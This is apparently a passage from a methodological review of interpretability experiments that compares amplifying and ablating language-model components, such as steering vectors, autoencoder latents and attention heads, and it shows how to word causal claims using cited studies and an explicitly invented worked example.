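Birardi and Paulo also tested the content of the amplified latents more directly, using Austin as the target for prompts about the 49 other states. They chose the latents to suppress in the same way each time and varied only the ones they amplified. Amplifying their labelled latents produced Austin for 40 of the 49 states, and amplifying a set of 22 that a person had picked and labelled produced it for 38. When they shuffled the labels on those 22, so that each swap amplified the wrong groups, none worked. Amplifying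 the 100 most influential latents, regardless of label, produced Austin for only 6 states.

However, the study doesn't show that removal alone is easy. In the main experiment, every swap suppressed some latents and amplified others, so the original answer may have disappeared because the amplified latents outweighed it. The suppression also went beyond removal, because it added −2 times each latent's contribution to the stream, which left −1 times the original. Birardi and Paulo nonetheless describe it as driving the contribution towards zero. Adding −1 times the contribution, with no amplification, would test removal.

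The default amplification of 20 also made redirection harder because it was often too strong. At 20, an attempt to change Indiana's capital to Arkansas's produced the meaningless token "tonode", while at 5 it produced "Little Rock". When the researchers searched for the best strength and groups of latents for each pair, the labelled latents produced the target in 72.8% of swaps for capitals, 77.8% for authors, 41.7% for founders and 18.9% for painters. Most successes came at strengths near 2.4 or 6.9.

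With a similar search over strengths, random latents reached at most 7.6%. (Their reported rate for capitals, 0.7%, is puzzling, because the best of several attempts shouldn't succeed less often than the 4.6% for single attempts. The gap is too wide for this to change the conclusion.)

Random edits that match the tested edit in number or length can still disrupt a model more or less than it does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore adds a control that changes the model's output on unrelated prompts by as much as the steering vector does. Across 109 combinations of settings, the steering vectors shifted the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while these controls and random vectors of the same length produced shifts near zero. Such a control would help separate suppression that depends on a latent's meaning from suppression caused by general disruption.

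### When the two signs get different prompts

In Srivastav's experiments, steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. The largest gap was in Qwen 3.5-9B, where 82.5% of outputs across the layers and strengths tested were successful when the target was English, compared with 6.6% when it was Chinese. An output was successful if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and was not too repetitive.

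But Srivastav tested the two signs on different prompts, steering towards Chinese on English prompts and towards English on Chinese prompts. The score for this language pair was also based on the share of Chinese characters, so text in any other script counted as English. To score well, steering towards English therefore only had to suppress Chinese, while steering towards Chinese had to produce it.

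Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because English also had an advantage over Spanish, and Srivastav scored that pair with a language classifier instead. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering succeeded 44.7% of the time towards English and 23.2% towards Spanish. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage. To separate the effect of the steering sign from that of the prompt, a researcher could steer both ways on the same prompts, choosing ones that the unedited model answers in each language about half the time.

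Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, also split their main tests by language. They looked for latents that help Gemma 2 9B solve mathematics problems in English but activate too weakly in languages with less training data. One such latent's activation peaked at 63.6 on English text and 28.0 on Korean. They amplified the selected latents on Thai, Korean and Vietnamese problems and suppressed them on English ones. Because each edit was tested on different languages, if only one had worked, the cause could have been either the edit or the language.

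Fortunately, they also subtracted the same vector on the original three languages. The table shows accuracy on 311 problems.

| Edit | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Add the selected latents | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Subtract them | 46.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| Add random latents | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |

The two edits have opposite effects in all three languages, as the hypothesis predicts. The signed part of the effect (half the difference between the two edits) is 1.3 points for Thai, 2.6 for Korean and 2.4 for Vietnamese. These effects are small, and the gain in Thai amounts to three problems. In Vietnamese, the random latents did better than the selected ones.

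Korean is the most convincing case. The selected latents raised the score there, while random ones lowered it. Suppressing the selected latents in English lowered the score by 6.8 points, compared with 1.8 for random ones. But Song and colleagues chose the latents using the model's right and wrong answers on the same benchmark, so new problems would make a stronger test.

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) tested both signs on the same 50 neutral prompts, such as a sentence about borrowing a library book, to avoid the problem of different inputs. The study follows work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its behaviour. Venkatesh built a good-news direction by subtracting activations on neutral prompts ("I just received an email about my PhD program today") from activations on matching good news, and built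 a bad-news direction in the same way. The score was the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "happy" minus that of a second group of words.

| Model | More positive after adding good news | More negative after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% of prompts | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92% | 84% |

The score rose steadily as Venkatesh increased the strength of the good-news direction from −20 (subtracting it) to 20 (adding it). The effect of the bad-news direction was weak and fairly flat in the Qwen models but strongly inverted in Llama, where adding the direction made the score more positive.

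Venkatesh took each direction from the layer where patching had the most effect, which was 14% to 27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53% to 66% for good news. Because the layers differ, the results don't establish that these models have a working direction for good news and none for bad news. The second group of words is also a problem, because most of them are neutral ("okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry"). An edit that made the reply more emotional could lower "okay" and "noted" and so raise the score, even if the emotion was sadness. Venkatesh found that two other word lists, one with words such as "failed" and "rejected", gave average scores of the same sign on the original prompts. Scoring the steered outputs with those lists would show whether Llama's inversion is real.

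### Inputs that move the wrong way

Subtracting the good-news direction made the score more negative on 70% of the prompts in Llama, so on the other 30% it had no effect or the opposite effect. An average can hide a minority this large. If two thirds of prompts gain 3 logits and one third lose 2, the average is a gain of 1.33, and readers who see only that average will think the vector works without knowing that it has the opposite effect on a third of the prompts.

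Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how common this is in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of questions about a model's preferences and personality, such as whether it would take $10 now or $100 in a week. For each set, Braun used 250 questions to build a steering vector, the average difference in activations between the answer that showed the behaviour and the one that didn't. Braun then added the vector to the model's activations on 500 new questions and recorded the change in the logit difference between the two answers.

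On average, steering moved the answers in the intended direction. But on about a third of the questions it moved them the other way, and for individual behaviours this share ranged from 3% to 50%. Even among the six behaviours easiest to steer, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts. Among the six hardest, the share was around half, and some of the average effects were negative.

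Braun tried seven kinds of training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and each resulting vector still moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. The vectors worked about equally well, even though some pointed in very different directions (cosine similarities went as low as 0.07).

Agreement among the individual differences was a better guide. Suppose two pairs of answers give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. So did behaviours whose activations on the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering direction.

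A summary can hide differences between adding and subtracting a vector, as well as differences between inputs. To rank behaviours, Braun averaged the logit difference at each of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A vector that raises the logit difference by 1 per unit when added, but has no effect when subtracted, gets a slope of 0.5. So does a vector that moves it by 0.5 per unit in both directions. The slope is a reasonable measure of overall steerability, but it can't be used to tell whether a vector works in both directions.

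Researchers can avoid both problems by running each prompt with the vector added, with it subtracted and without it, then reporting the changes for each prompt. If adding the vector weakens the target behaviour on a prompt and subtracting it strengthens that behaviour, the model is responding to the vector, but the vector has the wrong sign for that prompt.

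## What to conclude when removal and amplification disagree

Before explaining a disagreement, researchers should check that the two experiments edited the same layers and tokens by similar amounts. Che and Li used a refusal direction as a control, and projecting it out at every layer and token lowered refusals by 45 percentage points. Setting the direction at just one token to its average on answered prompts lowered refusals by only 6 points, because the signal remained everywhere else. Setting it at that token to its average on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points. The single-token results alone would suggest that the direction can trigger refusal but that refusal hardly depends on it.

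The comparison also needs new prompts, because a setting chosen for working well may have worked partly by luck. For *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj picked the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss on three general benchmarks within a limit, then retested it unchanged on new data. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still worked and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% with a limit of 3 points.

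### Amplification works and removal does not

When amplifying a component has an effect but removing it changes little, there are two main explanations. Other components may carry the same signal, or amplification may work through a pathway that the component's ordinary values never activate. Removing the suspected backups as well tests the first explanation, and setting the component to one of its ordinary values tests the second.

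Let D(A) be the drop in the behaviour after removing component A, D(B) the drop after removing its suspected backups, and D(A, B) the drop after removing them all. Then

A's contribution without its backups = D(A, B) − D(B).

If this is much larger than D(A), the backups were compensating when only A was removed. A large D(A, B) isn't enough by itself, because removing the backups alone could produce all of it.

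Neuroscientists have used the same design. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When the experimenters briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, its activity didn't recover in the time available. Either side could maintain the movement plan and restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

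In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name-copying heads does little damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To check whether the backups were specific to those three heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the originals in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. Removing a matched set didn't reveal the backups. When heads were ranked by how much their importance had grown after the removal, a known backup ranked above another head only 40% of the time, compared with 94% when the original three were removed.

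They also removed the main heads while holding the likely backups at their unedited outputs. The correct name's lead then fell sharply, so changes in the backups had been maintaining the lead. This doesn't establish that the backups had been dormant, since the counterweights in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* would give the same result.

The number of components a researcher must remove to change an answer varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied heads that favour what a model learned in training over what a picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 of these heads together changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases removing any one head alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Removing single heads still lowered the favoured answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so a researcher who measured logits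 would have seen some sign of their contribution before removing the group.

Joint removal is a bigger edit than single removal and can do more general damage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) subtracted three latents associated with philosophical talk from Qwen3-1.7B. At the same coefficient, subtracting one latent left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but subtracting all three sometimes produced text that kept a recipe's layout but was filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs. It happened in none of the 360 outputs produced by subtracting five other sets of three latents, matched for total length. However, those sets made between 8.3% and 54.2% of outputs break down in more ordinary ways, compared with 4.2% for the original set. A fall in the target behaviour after a joint removal therefore means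 little without a matched set for comparison.

The second test is paired installation, in which the unknown-entity latent had little effect. Combining the two tests gives four possible results:

| | Joint removal reveals a contribution | Joint removal reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural value produces the behaviour** | A is one of several carriers | A's signal is enough, but the behaviour can also take a route the researcher hasn't found |
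| **Natural value does little** | A contributes but can't produce the behaviour alone | Amplification probably works only at extreme values |

The bottom-right result depends on how hard the researcher looked for backups, so a paper should say how many candidates it tested.

### Removal works and amplification does not

The easiest explanation to check is a ceiling effect, where the behaviour is already so frequent that amplification can't increase it much. To test for this, the researcher repeats the amplification on prompts where the component is active but the behaviour is weak, and measures logits as well as rates. A rate near zero causes the same problem for detecting decreases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered a model whose rate of telling the truth to a rival was already zero, and the rate stayed at zero in 1,000 trials at each steering strength. That result rules out an increase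 of more than about 0.3 percentage points, but the rate could not have fallen.

If the behaviour still has room to increase, amplifying the component may have no effect unless a partner component is amplified too. In the earlier min(A, B) example, doubling either signal alone has no effect, while doubling both doubles the behaviour. Testing for this takes four runs: neither raised, A raised, B raised and both raised. The earlier interaction formula, with 1 for a raised component and 0 for an unedited one, then measures how much raising both adds beyond the separate effects of raising each. A fifth run, raising A with an unrelated component, checks that the gain doesn't come from making a larger edit. Candidate partners are components that feed the same later component as A and that noising identifies but denoising misses.

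Interaction effects are common enough to matter in practice. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested 1,024 combinations of 16 steering latents in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions. Predicting the ranking of the combinations from each latent's separate effect gave a fidelity of 0.587. Including interactions between pairs of latents raised it to 0.779 on combinations not used for fitting.

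Amplification can also fail a test of accuracy because its effect is too strong. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) looked for neurons that a vision-language model uses to name the emotion in a picture. The neurons for sadness passed the removal test, but at every positive steering strength the model answered "sadness" for at least 98.6% of the pictures, so its accuracy was no better than chance. A researcher who counted sadness answers instead of measuring accuracy would call this a complete success.

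The same paper uses two quantities from signal detection theory that separate these readings. Let H be the share of sad pictures that the model calls sad, F the share of other pictures that it calls sad, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F),

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Sensitivity measures how well the model tells sad pictures from others, and the criterion measures how much evidence it needs before it answers "sad". Suppose a component affects only the criterion, and half the pictures are sad:

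| Component | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 20% | 5% | 0.84 | 1.26 | 58% |
| Unedited | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 65% |
| Amplified | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 65% |

Both edits move the criterion by the same amount, but removal lowers accuracy by 7 points while amplification leaves it unchanged. The component makes the model more likely to output "sad" without helping it recognise sadness. The same analysis applies to any behaviour that is right in some cases and wrong in others, such as refusing or abstaining.

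The remaining explanation is damage to the model, which can affect either experiment. Too much amplification can make the text incoherent before the behaviour increases, in which case smaller steps should reveal an increase. Alternatively, the behaviour may have dropped after removal because the replacement value harmed the model. Researchers can test whether the drop was specific to the component by replacing its value with one from a matched prompt and by removing other components with outputs of similar size.

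### Both push the behaviour the same way

Damage is the first suspect here, and the usual checks can miss it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a Qwen latent whose label was about disclaimers, such as the model's saying that it has no feelings. They asked the model about its identity and recorded two rates at each strength:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
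| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model switched to a contemplative voice and talked about pondering the nature of thought. A standard detector for loops and very short answers found no problems, but most of these answers repeated the same phrases. Only 12 of 96 had varied vocabulary and no repeated run of five words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. So the change of voice was real, but much of the text was also damaged. Another latent gave a similar curve because its output broke down. At +1000, philosophical words almost disappeared, and 88.9% of the outputs were loops or word salad.

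In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting a disclaimer latent at a strength of 200 cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as normal. The latent's label predicts the drop in disclaimers but not the change in voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 latents in Qwen and found no other clean switch. They attribute this to the text degrading at the strengths where one would appear.

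If the model's text is coherent, the behaviour may be strongest near the component's normal value. Multipliers close to 1, such as 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, can test this, because the behaviour should weaken smoothly on both sides of the peak.

When the suspected cause is a match between two signals, a sharper test is to amplify one and then raise the other to match. In the earlier example, the behaviour is 1 minus the gap between A and B, both normally 1. Raising A to 1.2 lowers the behaviour to 0.8, and raising B to 1.2 as well brings it back to 1. A second edit should rarely repair general damage, so a recovery like this would be strong evidence for matching.

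### The dispute over which test to trust

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) chose steering over removal to study how Gemma 3 4B represents its usual assistant voice, the characters it role-plays and the characters in its stories. They steered each autoencoder latent up and down by twice its highest recorded activation. They rejected removal because an autoencoder may split one concept between several latents, and the model may hold the same information at several tokens, so removing one latent could leave other copies. In a preliminary check, removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they already associated with it.

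Danilov and colleagues describe that check in one sentence, without numbers, and it supports their choice only if the association was right. Latents that can steer a behaviour but that the model doesn't use would give the same result. The researchers acknowledge that steering takes the model off-distribution and that their fixed strength is a convention, so they interpret only the direction and consistency of an effect, not how it varies with strength.

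Consistency was a weak filter. A latent passed if steering it had the same effect on at least 10 of 12 outputs in at least two groups of tests. Of 50 random directions at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 also passed. But none of these brought out the assistant's voice or habits, as 15 of the selected latents did. At the selected latents' rate, about three or four of the random directions should have done this. Finding none is fairly good evidence that this kind of effect was specific to the selected latents.

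Che and Li take the opposite view. In their terms, steering a latent to check its label tests control, but doesn't show whether the latent's natural value is enough or whether the model uses it. Their results support this, since a latent that strongly steered abstention carried little of the natural difference. But their results also support part of Danilov and colleagues' case, because removing the refusal direction at one token greatly understated its role.

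Danilov and colleagues are right that a failed single removal is poor evidence against a component. They haven't shown that redundancy explains the failures, but removing the related latents together could show whether it does. If that joint removal weakens the behaviour, and the drop is clearly smaller when the latent under study is left in place, redundancy was hiding that latent's role. If the latent's natural value also has no effect, and a thorough search finds no backups, Che and Li's reading is better.

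A finding from Danilov and colleagues would make a good test case. Eleven latents make text more literary when added and bring out the assistant's voice when subtracted. Nine of them are almost inactive in ordinary assistant replies, so setting one of these to zero during a story would give it roughly the value it has in those replies. The published edit goes far below zero. Weaker steering, at a quarter to half of a typical peak activation, generally moved the model's internal state in the expected directions, which is encouraging, but that experiment measured activations and not the text. If zeroing the latents, alone or together, made the assistant's voice appear in stories, the result would support a claim about use.

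### What the results entitle a researcher to say

Joshi and colleagues ask for more than the two experiments. They hold that calling a steering direction the model's honesty variable, for example, also requires evidence that the direction works across different kinds of prompts, affects little else, and combines properly with other edits. In their view, successful patching doesn't show that a component is the only route to the behaviour. They are also wary of calling a component "necessary" after removing it, because necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt, which depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

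That is stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda's use of the word, which is always relative to a chosen pair of prompts. Either usage is defensible. A writer can avoid choosing between them by describing the edit, as in "removing the head lowered the margin by 2 logits on these prompts".

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5% of 185 claims used wording that readers could take as stronger than the method supported. Recurring examples included "controls" after a steering experiment and "necessary" after an ablation. A language model did most of the labelling, and the figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases are treated more leniently. The study measured wording, so it doesn't imply that half the findings are wrong.

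Hu and colleagues make a different distinction, between causal relevance and causal role. An edit that changes the behaviour shows that the component is relevant, but several accounts of what the component does may fit the same change. They give the example of the zebra finch. Suddenly silencing one of the bird's song regions disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to that region the bird sings badly only for a while and then recovers. They explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the regions downstream, so its immediate effect doesn't isolate what the silenced region does.

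Removing a component from a language model is more like temporarily silencing a brain region than lesioning it. Later layers may compensate within the same run, but their weights can't adapt to the loss. If removal has a large effect, part of it may therefore come from later layers receiving a signal they can't handle. Briefly retraining the model without the component would be closer to a lesion, but if the model recovered, that would show only that it can learn to manage without the component.

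To establish a component's role and not just its relevance, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation it performs and predicting which later quantities should change, which shouldn't, and when. If a head is supposed to copy a name, changing the name at its source should change what the head writes, while changing the verb shouldn't. Amplification alone can't distinguish a component that copies names from one that merely favours a name, because amplifying either may raise the same logit.

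### From raw numbers to a claim

Suppose latent 4127 of an autoencoder at layer 12 of a model is labeled "medical caution". A researcher writes 200 pairs of questions, each with one question about a mild symptom and one about a serious symptom, and counts the replies that recommend seeing a doctor. The latent's highest value on ordinary text is 20. Every edit is at layer 12, on the last token of the prompt. The researcher used other questions to choose the edit strengths and the suspected backups. All the numbers are invented.

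| Edit | Questions | Replies recommending a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mild | 40 of 200 |
| Clamp 4127 at 60 | Mild | 150 |
| Random direction, same length as the clamping edit | Mild | 60 |
| Copy 4127's value from the serious question | Mild | 58 |
| Random direction, same length as the copying edit | Mild | 41 |
| None | Serious | 160 of 200 |
| Copy 4127's value from the mild question | Serious | 154 |
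| Copy two backups' values from the mild question | Serious | 148 |
| Copy the values of 4127 and both backups | Serious | 110 |
| Copy the values of both backups and an unrelated latent | Serious | 146 |

Clamping the latent raises recommendations by 55 percentage points and removing it lowers them by 3, so amplification works and removal seems not to. But the clamped value is three times the highest natural one, and a random edit of the same length adds 10 points. Setting the latent to natural values adds 9 points. Without edits, recommendations differ by 60 points between serious and mild questions, so the installation fraction is 9/60 = 0.15 and the removal fraction is 3/60 = 0.05.

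Once the backups are removed, removing latent 4127 lowers recommendations from 148 to 110, or 19 points, while removing an unrelated latent lowers them by 1. The backups therefore masked most of 4127's effect on serious questions when it was removed alone.

Each comparison uses the same questions twice, so its uncertainty depends on how many replies changed. If b replies changed one way and c the other, out of n, then

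difference = (b − c)/n,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the 9-point gain came from 24 of the 200 replies gaining a recommendation and 6 losing one. The standard error is then √(30 − 18²/200)/200 = 0.027, and the 95% interval is about 4 to 14 points. If removing 4127 alone made 10 replies lose a recommendation and 4 gain one, the interval runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 1. If removing 4127 after its backups made 44 replies lose one and 6 gain one, the interval runs from a fall of 13 points to a fall of 25.

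Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask authors to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section devoted to this. One assumption here is that the results don't depend on how the researcher writes values into the stream. Because the researcher wrote them along the latents' decoder directions, the main comparisons should be repeated with another method. If the results differ, the claim holds only for the decoder edit.

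"Latent 4127 controls medical caution" would be a poor summary of these results. A properly worded claim is longer:

In 200 matched pairs of questions, one about mild symptoms and one about serious symptoms, we copied latent 4127's value from one question to the other at layer 12 and the last prompt token, writing it along the decoder direction. Copying the value from the serious question to the mild one raised the share of replies recommending a doctor from 20% to 29% (95% interval for the gain: 4 to 14 points). Copying it from the mild question to the serious one had no clear effect alone (80% to 77%), but lowered the share from 74% to 55% when we had already copied two other latents from mild to serious. Clamping the latent at 60, three times its highest recorded value, raised the share on mild questions from 20% to 75%, compared with 30% for a random direction of the same length.

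A shorter version for an abstract would be, "On these questions, latent 4127 contributes to recommendations to see a doctor, and two other latents largely make up for its removal."
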